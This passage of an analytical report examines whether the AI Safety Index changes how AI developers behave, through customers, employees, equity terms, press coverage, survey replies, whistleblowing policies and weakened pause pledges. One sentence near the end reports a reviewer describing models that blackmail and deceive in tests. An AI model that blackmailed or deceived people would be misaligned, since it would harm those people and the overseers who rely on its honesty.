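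Business customers can therefore leave, but they seem to do so mostly for reasons other than safety rankings. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter in which the Index again ranked it first. Mowshowitz blames disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI, though he also mentions seasonal demand as a possible cause. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so customers evidently move quickly to newer models. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its AI spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

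Safety reputation is most likely to decide a sale when two models are about equally good and cost about the same. That may happen more often if the gaps between leading models narrow, as Anthropic warns they could. But Anthropic also told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. Buyers who switch to the best new model every few months would leave a developer that fell behind long before its precautions could earn it a better score in the next edition of the Index.

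## Job moves, pay and open letters: what employees of AI developers can change

Losing a researcher can hurt an AI developer more than losing one customer's spending, because the researcher takes years of experience to a competitor and sometimes brings colleagues along.

Employees may be able to put pressure on AI developers because their skills are scarce. Relatively few people have the experience to train and improve the most capable models, and their work can determine how quickly a developer advances, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). They can also join a competitor or start a company. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google within a day of each other, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left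 Google DeepMind to start his own company and raised $1.1 billion.

Many of these people also say they care about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried that it was becoming too commercial and neglecting safeguards, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If enough specialists refused to work for badly graded developers, those developers would fall behind. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, which supports this reasoning, refusing to work for a company hurts it most when it cannot easily replace the people who refuse.

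Anthropic's history also shows how leaving a company over safety can backfire. OpenAI continued without Anthropic's founders and released ChatGPT in 2022, while they started another company competing to build frontier AI. Employees who move may raise standards at their new employer, but they also help it build more capable models.

### Who gains staff and who loses them

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database that tracks over 650 million professionals, found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. No other major AI developer kept as high a share. Later SignalFire figures, quoted by the technology news site OODAloop, compare how many engineers each company hired with how many it lost.

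Nolan reports newer data from Zeki Data, a British company. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and sales staff.

| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per leaver, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers hired per leaver, 2025 (Zeki) |
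|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |

Anthropic comes first in every column and has the highest grade in the *AI Safety Index*. But its figure in the last column is about eight times the one in the column before, so the numbers depend heavily on whom the researchers count. Public information can also be out of date, as when two engineers reportedly moved from Anthropic to Meta in 2025 without updating their social media profiles.

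Growth explains much of Anthropic's lead in hires per leaver. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. If two developers each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them, the one growing by 152% must hire 1,620 people, or about 16 for every leaver, while the one growing by 27% must hire 370, or fewer than four for every leaver. The ratio makes the faster-growing developer look far more attractive, although researchers were equally likely to leave either one.

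SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they depend partly on the size of each company. If a company with 4,000 engineers and one with 500 each lose 2% of them to the other, 80 people move one way and ten move the other, which is a ratio of eight to one with no difference in loyalty. SignalFire said that some of the flow was to be expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had many long-serving staff who were ready to move.

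The retention figures avoid both problems because they follow the same people over time. However, almost all the decisions to stay or leave in SignalFire's sample came before the first edition of the *AI Safety Index* appeared in December 2024, so the Index cannot have caused Anthropic's lead. A reputation for safety might have, but Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, and a far larger share than OpenAI, which now scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the Index.

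Where people went after leaving Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 only loosely matches the companies' grades in the Index. Zeki found that 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which both score higher than Google DeepMind. Another 21% went to Meta, which scores much lower. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Google DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. The companies that gained most there were Anthropic and Mistral, which have the best and worst scores in the Index respectively.

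Three current and two former Google DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of generous cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, including a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI.

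Safety grades were not among these reasons. Five people are too few to represent the whole company, but someone who leaves out of frustration that their employer is falling behind is unlikely to choose the next one for its willingness to slow down.

### Offers of a hundred million dollars

In 2025 Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers with pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars, some possibly exceeding a billion, according to TechRepublic. Microsoft offered less, with salaries above $400,000 for top engineers and nearly $2 million in shares on joining. Competition for staff continued in 2026, when Nolan compared salaries at the richest AI companies with those of professional athletes and wrote that shares could make early employees billionaires.

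The wage experiments described earlier suggest that ordinary concern about an employer's conduct would not stop researchers from accepting such offers. Skilled workers in Brazil would give up an estimated 15% of their pay to work for a responsible employer. A researcher with the same preference would leave once a less responsible employer offered about 18% more, and Meta could offer several times as much.

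But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said several employees turned Meta down and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He declined to match the offers, arguing that an employee should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick her. He thought Meta was trying to buy something money cannot buy, "alignment with the mission". An employee who rejects ten times her pay values her current job far more than the participants in any of the wage experiments did.

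Amodei has an interest in this explanation, and staying at Anthropic has also paid very well. Some shareholders, including current and former employees, sold shares for $25.91 each in a sale the company organised in April 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 on the stock exchange in November, so a researcher who kept $10 million worth in April had about $43 million worth seven months later. Employees who turned Meta down in 2025 could not have known this, but they had good reason to expect their shares to rise.

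Safety probably matters most in choosing an employer when pay is similar. TechRepublic reports that when several companies offer about the same pay, younger AI researchers often choose between them based on mission and values. Many entered the field before it was lucrative. A ranking could influence such a decision, although the mission that attracts a researcher might equally be curing diseases or being the first to build highly capable AI.

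### Shares and the freedom to leave

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees usually earn these gradually, a process called vesting, and lose whatever has not vested if they resign.

Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what holders would have to pay for the shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Holders could already exercise about half of these, but the other $48.1 billion had not yet vested. That averages roughly $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, though Anthropic does not disclose how the options are distributed, and early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

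Unvested shares discourage employees from resigning in protest more than from moving to a rival. A competitor that badly wants a researcher can compensate her for the shares she forfeits, but a university, a charity or a government safety institute almost certainly cannot. Employees who object to the whole AI race, and not only to their own employer, therefore lose the most money by leaving.

A lock-up is the period after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell freely. Anthropic's applies to both current and former employees. Those who leave keep the shares they have already earned, but the lock-up keeps much of their wealth tied to the company's share price. A former employee who reveals a dangerous practice during this period could reduce the value of shares she can't yet sell.

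The restrictions on selling Anthropic shares are loosening. Directors and staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. That came to as many as 316 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, or about $26 billion at the offer price. Eligible holders may sell another 35% once Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

Before Anthropic's listing, its staff depended on the company for chances to sell their shares. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to 20% of each person's shares, capped at $2 million per person, but only from people who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A private company that decides who may sell, and when, has leverage over employees who criticize it, even after they leave. OpenAI's employees still depend on their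 company in this way.

Wealth can also free employees to resign on principle, because they no longer need the salary. When SpaceX listed, about 400 current and former employees had stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune (2026). If many employees at Anthropic have been waiting for financial security before leaving or speaking out, departures should rise in 2027 as the lock-up ends. A rise would not prove that they had been waiting for this reason, since some people will leave to retire.

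### How much Anthropic depends on its staff

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic names failure to retain key staff among the risks to its business. Most companies that list their shares give a similar warning, so it is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

Anthropic earned about $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the 12 months to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A few hundred resignations could in principle disrupt a very valuable business. But the revenue figure is an average, and the company would not lose $6.6 million with each departure.

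Anthropic's models may be making some of its staff easier to replace. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If a developer needs fewer engineers for the same work, losing some of them does it less harm. The people who decide what to build and judge whether it works may become more valuable, since each directs far more work. More code does not necessarily mean better research, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's reliance on its staff has changed.

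Developers also recruit well beyond the few people who already train frontier models. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer found that Anthropic's recruits come most often from Google and Meta, but also from the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks. Applicants seem eager, and the founder of an interview-coaching company told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000. Engineers from Stripe can fill many of the posts that a boycott might leave empty, though they cannot immediately replace a leading AI researcher.

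Anthropic's employees have little formal power over the company because the founders can outvote them. But if Mowshowitz is right that the founders need employees' votes to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, employees could withhold those votes.

### Four collective campaigns

The most powerful employee campaign at an AI developer helped return Sam Altman to his job as OpenAI's chief executive. The board dismissed him in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had removed him had resigned.

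Almost everything favoured the employees. More than nine in ten had signed, another company was ready to hire them all, and the board could meet their demand immediately. Microsoft and other investors were pressing for the same result. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that staff also had money at stake, because they owned shares and the crisis threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion.

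OpenAI's employees helped to defeat the board that was meant to restrain the company. OpenAI had given its directors no duty to increase shareholders' profits, so that they could put safety first. Many employees may have thought the board had acted unfairly or incompetently, so their actions don't show that they opposed safety.

The second campaign involved far fewer people. In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned, including Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

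Within about a week, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreement. Nobody had organised a mass walkout. The company gave in because the terms were embarrassing, in writing and easy to remove. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI developers, mostly from OpenAI, asked for broader protection in the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to accept open criticism and set up anonymous ways to report danger, which would have required much more than deleting a clause.

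The third campaign concerned military work. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The signatories feared that the Pentagon would play the companies off against each other, so they wanted staff at each company to know that people at the other shared their position.

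OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon anyway, then promised tighter limits on domestic surveillance. The letter may have contributed to those limits, but so may the customers who were deleting ChatGPT at the same time. The signatories had much less leverage than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. A few hundred people are well under 1% of Google's workforce, and the signatories appealed to solidarity instead of threatening to resign.

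*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, addressed a harder problem, because no single employer controls how fast the industry moves. A developer that slows down alone can expect its rivals to overtake it. In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The letter may have encouraged him, but he had been warning about the dangers of AI for years.

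Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept the evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. Employees who ask it to hold back are therefore asking it to give up something it has told investors it needs to compete.

The campaigns that succeeded quickly, in 2023 and 2024, each asked one company for one thing it could do within days. The two from 2026 asked for restraint that would help competitors, and won partial concessions at most. The number of people involved does not fully explain the difference, since the campaign against the non-disparagement terms succeeded with far fewer people than signed the military letter.

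### Resigning over safety

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, resigned from Anthropic, the developer with the highest safety grade. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from AI and other connected crises, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

OpenAI kept its agreement with the Pentagon after Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over it in March. She said the company should have thought longer about surveillance without a judge's approval and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

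The public can learn things from such resignations that it cannot learn from a grade, because the people leaving give up money and know the company from the inside. But the company can usually replace them. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, according to Zeki, even though Leike and other safety researchers left in 2024.

Departures can also leave fewer people arguing for caution inside the company. Leike called for a "cultural change" at OpenAI, and by the end of the month he had moved to Anthropic. He could continue his research there, but he could no longer argue for that change in OpenAI's meetings. If low grades drive away the employees who care most about safety, the developers that most need internal critics will have the fewest, and the remaining staff will be less likely to object to risky decisions.

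### What employees know and a ranking does not tell them

Employees usually know more about their own company than the people who grade it. A developer's security engineers can see how much it spends on protecting its models from theft, but the Future of Life Institute cannot. Leike knew how OpenAI treated safety research because he led some of it. Kalinowski objected to a particular contract, and the researchers at DeepMind had to follow the new publishing rules themselves. Reviewers can grade such events only afterwards, and only if they become public. A low grade is therefore unlikely to prompt an insider to resign.

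A ranking can still tell employees something about other companies. Someone unhappy at OpenAI may know little about how Google DeepMind tests its models, and a comparison could help her decide where to go next. Specialisation also limits what people know about their own employer. In a company of several thousand people, someone who designs data centres may never have met the team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

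A ranking is more useful to applicants than to current employees, especially to engineers from companies such as Stripe who don't know anyone at an AI developer. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff joined after the first edition of the Index was published. Any of them could have looked up the company's grade before accepting, though the hiring figures do not show how many did.

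As with other employers, a bad grade does a developer little harm unless it deters applicants who are hard to replace or unusually good at the work. Leading researchers are both, but they also tend to have the best contacts inside each company, so they need a ranking least.

Employees can also use a grade to argue for a change. Suppose they have spent a year asking for a confidential way to report safety problems, and their managers keep putting it off. If the next edition of the Index marks the company below its main rival for protecting whistleblowers, the employees can show the board that a competitor already does better. This is most likely to work when the company gives up little by making the change, as with OpenAI's exit terms. A low grade for existential safety would be a weaker argument, because improving that grade could mean delaying a profitable model.

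Reviewers who rely mostly on public evidence also learn a great deal from insiders who describe what happened at a developer. Terms like those OpenAI dropped in 2024 would have kept much of this information from them. A publisher may therefore gain more when employees can speak freely than when they read its grades.

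## Press coverage and the developers' own replies to safety rankings

Most people who could act on a safety grade will never read the report behind it, so they depend largely on journalists to learn about it. News coverage can bring a ranking to the attention of legislators, investors, customers and employees, and it can embarrass managers into acting before any of those readers do. Johnson's study of workplace fines found that press releases about the fines can make employers safer, but those releases named companies that had broken the law.

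Journalists also supply some of the evidence for the grades. The Future of Life Institute credits investigative reporters with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. For instance, its reviewers gave xAI an F on current harms and criticised it over reports that people had used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. An advertiser that leaves X afterwards may be reacting to the scandal rather than the grade.

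### Two editions in the news

The institute released the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* on the 2nd of that month. Three days later, Fortune republished a story from the newsletter Tech Brew, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), with a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with broken promises across the industry. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by NDTV opened with Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to deal with existential threats.

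If a headline names Meta, Meta's managers have a reason to do better than their rivals so that the company isn't named next time. They don't have that reason if the headline blames "AI companies" in general, although such a headline may persuade a legislator that the whole industry needs rules.

All three stories appeared within days of a release, which is normal for news but doesn't suit buyers. For example, a hospital choosing a chatbot in March would have to remember a headline from December.

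None of the three stories included advice for readers on what to do with the grades. Kulp devoted much of his story to Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute. Tegmark called for "an FDA for AI", a regulator like the American agency that approves medicines, and complained that the law regulates sandwich shops more strictly than AI. eWeek's advice to purchasing teams was more practical, but it was written for a specialist audience.

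AFP also misreported the ranking by swapping Z.ai, which came fifth, with DeepSeek, which came eighth. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, and an investor who relied on that passage would have thought the company had failed the assessment. Axios was more careful, and warned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI and that several reviewers share its fears. That warning helps readers judge the grades but also gives sceptics a reason to dismiss them.

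### Who answered the survey

The institute's best evidence that companies pay attention is that five of the eight replied to its survey in December 2025, including every American developer except Meta. The institute's own announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this a "win for transparency".

In 2026 Meta replied, but xAI did not, the first time it had failed to since the Index began. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply either. Tegmark told Axios that more than half the companies had taken part, despite little initial interest, and said, "It shows that they care." But the number of replies stayed at five while the Index grew from eight companies to nine, so the share that replied fell from 63% to 56%.

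Companies also have a reason to answer that is unrelated to safety, because answering is one of the 37 indicators. If every indicator in a domain counted equally, going from no credit to full credit on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score. xAI, which did not answer, missed a D- by 0.05. Answering might have earned it that grade, though reviewers choose their own weights and honest answers might have exposed other weaknesses.

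Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the edition for which it responded to the institute, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh in an edition for which it gave no response. Some of that movement may reflect how much information the reviewers had rather than what the companies did. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use in 2026, so a company's grade could have changed even if its conduct did not.

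Tegmark's stronger claim is that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". This is plausible, because an employee who has to answer its 35 questions must find out, for example, who outside the company tested its latest model, and may discover that nobody did. Law schools similarly took on new work to supply the figures used in their ranking. But Tegmark runs the organisation that publishes the Index, and Axios quoted no company confirming his claim.

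### Mistral's defence

Mistral did not respond to the institute's survey, although Tegmark told AFP that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about it. After coming last, Mistral gave comments to both AFP and Axios, which suggests that it cared at least a little about how last place looked.

Mistral defended itself in its reply and did not promise to improve. It publishes its model weights, so customers can run and alter the models themselves. It told AFP that the framework did not suit this approach, and told Axios that business customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous.

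The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. AFP noted that the three Chinese developers in the Index also publish open models and also scored poorly.

But much of the Index applies equally to open and closed models. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases its models. Testing before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Mistral received an F for current harms, partly because of weak results on safety benchmarks, while Alibaba Cloud, which also publishes open models, received a C-.

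### Whistleblowing policies

When Kulp asked about progress, Tegmark cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. But by the Summer 2026 edition, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy. The institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta had either shared details through the survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

The Index may have encouraged this, since it grades both how public a policy is and how good it is. But companies also had other reasons to do it. OpenAI had already faced a scandal in 2024 over exit terms that silenced former employees. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Developers that have to set up a reporting channel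 anyway lose little by describing it publicly.

Policies have also improved more than conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Employees can now find out where to send a warning, but even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates a report and checks that the system works.

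### Fuller safety frameworks

Meta's safety framework now explains in more detail how the company identifies risks and how it thinks they could unfold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also published fuller versions of their frameworks. The institute itself links these changes to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Many developers had also promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, months before the first edition of the Index.

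A rough comparison helps separate the effect of the ranking from that of the law. All five developers with frameworks are American or belong to an American company. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also received poor grades in December 2025, but American law puts much less pressure on them, and none of the three had published a framework by the Summer 2026 edition. If poor grades alone were enough to make developers publish frameworks, at least one of the three might have done so. Mistral has no framework either, but it had never received a grade before July 2026, so it can't show how companies respond to one.

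The comparison is not conclusive. Chinese companies have different regulators and customers, and a low grade from an American nonprofit may embarrass them less. The ranking could also have influenced what American developers wrote, even if the law made them write something. A researcher could test this by checking whether the passages added in each new version of Meta's framework follow the wording of the law or the institute's recommendations. Those recommendations include measurable danger thresholds and outside audits, which some published frameworks still lack.

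### Weaker promises to pause

While the frameworks grew longer, the four highest-ranked developers weakened their pledges to pause development near danger thresholds.

| Developer | Change to its promise, according to the reviewers | Overall grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Now only considers a pause, depending on what competitors do | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently | C+ to C |
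| Google DeepMind | Has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions | C to C |
| Meta | Has backed away from its pause commitments | D to D+ |

Only OpenAI received a lower overall grade than in the previous edition, and it narrowly missed keeping its C+. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. The reviewers graded whole documents, and Anthropic's had the most detailed definitions and thresholds. A company can therefore make up for dropping a demanding promise with better documentation. Axios's headline drew more attention to the retreat than the overall grades did.

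Competition is the most obvious reason for the retreat, since a developer that pauses alone may fall behind. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But all three would do so only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. These statements came before the July edition appeared, so coverage of it cannot have prompted them.

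The law may also have contributed. California can fine a large developer that does not follow its own framework, and the risk of a fine, like the threat of shareholder lawsuits, discourages firm promises.

### What Anthropic told investors about its reputation

Anthropic, the highest-ranked developer, warned in its prospectus that its brand and financial results could suffer if it fails to manage the risks of its models, NDTV Profit reports. It added that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could judge wrongly.

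Speaking publicly about safety carries a different risk. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The company might face investigations, lose government contracts to rivals or have more trouble getting visas for its staff. The prospectus does not name President Trump, but he had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway, and Axios concluded that the company has no plans to change its behaviour (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*).

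The Index rewards companies for warning the public about extreme risks and for how they engage with safety legislation. Anthropic has told investors that such activity could provoke the government, which makes a good grade less attractive than it looks. The company also warned that staying quiet on a sensitive issue could anger customers, employees or campaigners.

Every prospectus lists risks, but Anthropic's list is unusually long. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that risks took up about 80 of 261 pages (31%) in a draft that Reuters reviewed, compared with 38 of 277 (14%) in SpaceX's prospectus. The draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" with uncertain returns, but gave no figure for Anthropic's spending on it. The company had separately reported that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in one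 week of July.

Journalists used Anthropic's prospectus to question its image, without relying on a safety ranking. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" and contrasted them with the company's admission that it might not achieve that purpose. Anthropic declined to comment, citing the rules that limit what a company may say while it is preparing to list. During that period, it had little chance to answer critics except through the prospectus.

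A safety grade would be awkward to advertise. Anthropic came first with a C+, which most customers would consider mediocre. Advertising the grade would also invite the charge of "safety-washing", which one of the Index's reviewers made against companies that promote their products as safer than others when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

### Reaching legislators

Legislators may be the press's most useful audience, because a law can bind every developer at once. Anthropic and OpenAI say they would accept a pause only if their competitors did the same, and a government can require every company in its jurisdiction to pause. A ranking also needs far fewer readers to succeed this way, since one committee chair who takes up a finding could have more effect than thousands of shoppers.

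The institute is plainly trying to reach this audience, and it invites comments from regulators so that it can make the Index more useful to them. The July edition appeared in the same week as a UN conference on AI in Geneva, where one of its reviewers, Stuart Russell, spoke about models that blackmail and deceive in tests. The institute's other lobbying includes a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, launched in February 2026, and in March it announced that Florida's governor had directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from AI companions.

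Access to politicians does not show that they use the grades. Florida's project involves training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm, neither of which requires a ranking of developers. Laws also influence the Index, since the institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant laws in California, New York and Illinois to help them interpret the evidence. If a new law requires something the Index also includes, the legislators may have had the idea first. Better evidence that politicians use the Index would be a committee report that cites it, or a legal requirement that appeared among its indicators before anyone proposed it in a bill.

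Legislators would probably find the detailed findings more useful than the grades. The Summer 2026 edition reports that almost no developer obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that no developer ran a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause serious harm. A law could require such reviews or trials. Axios and AFP reported the grades and rankings but mentioned neither finding, so a legislator who read only that coverage would not have learned of them.
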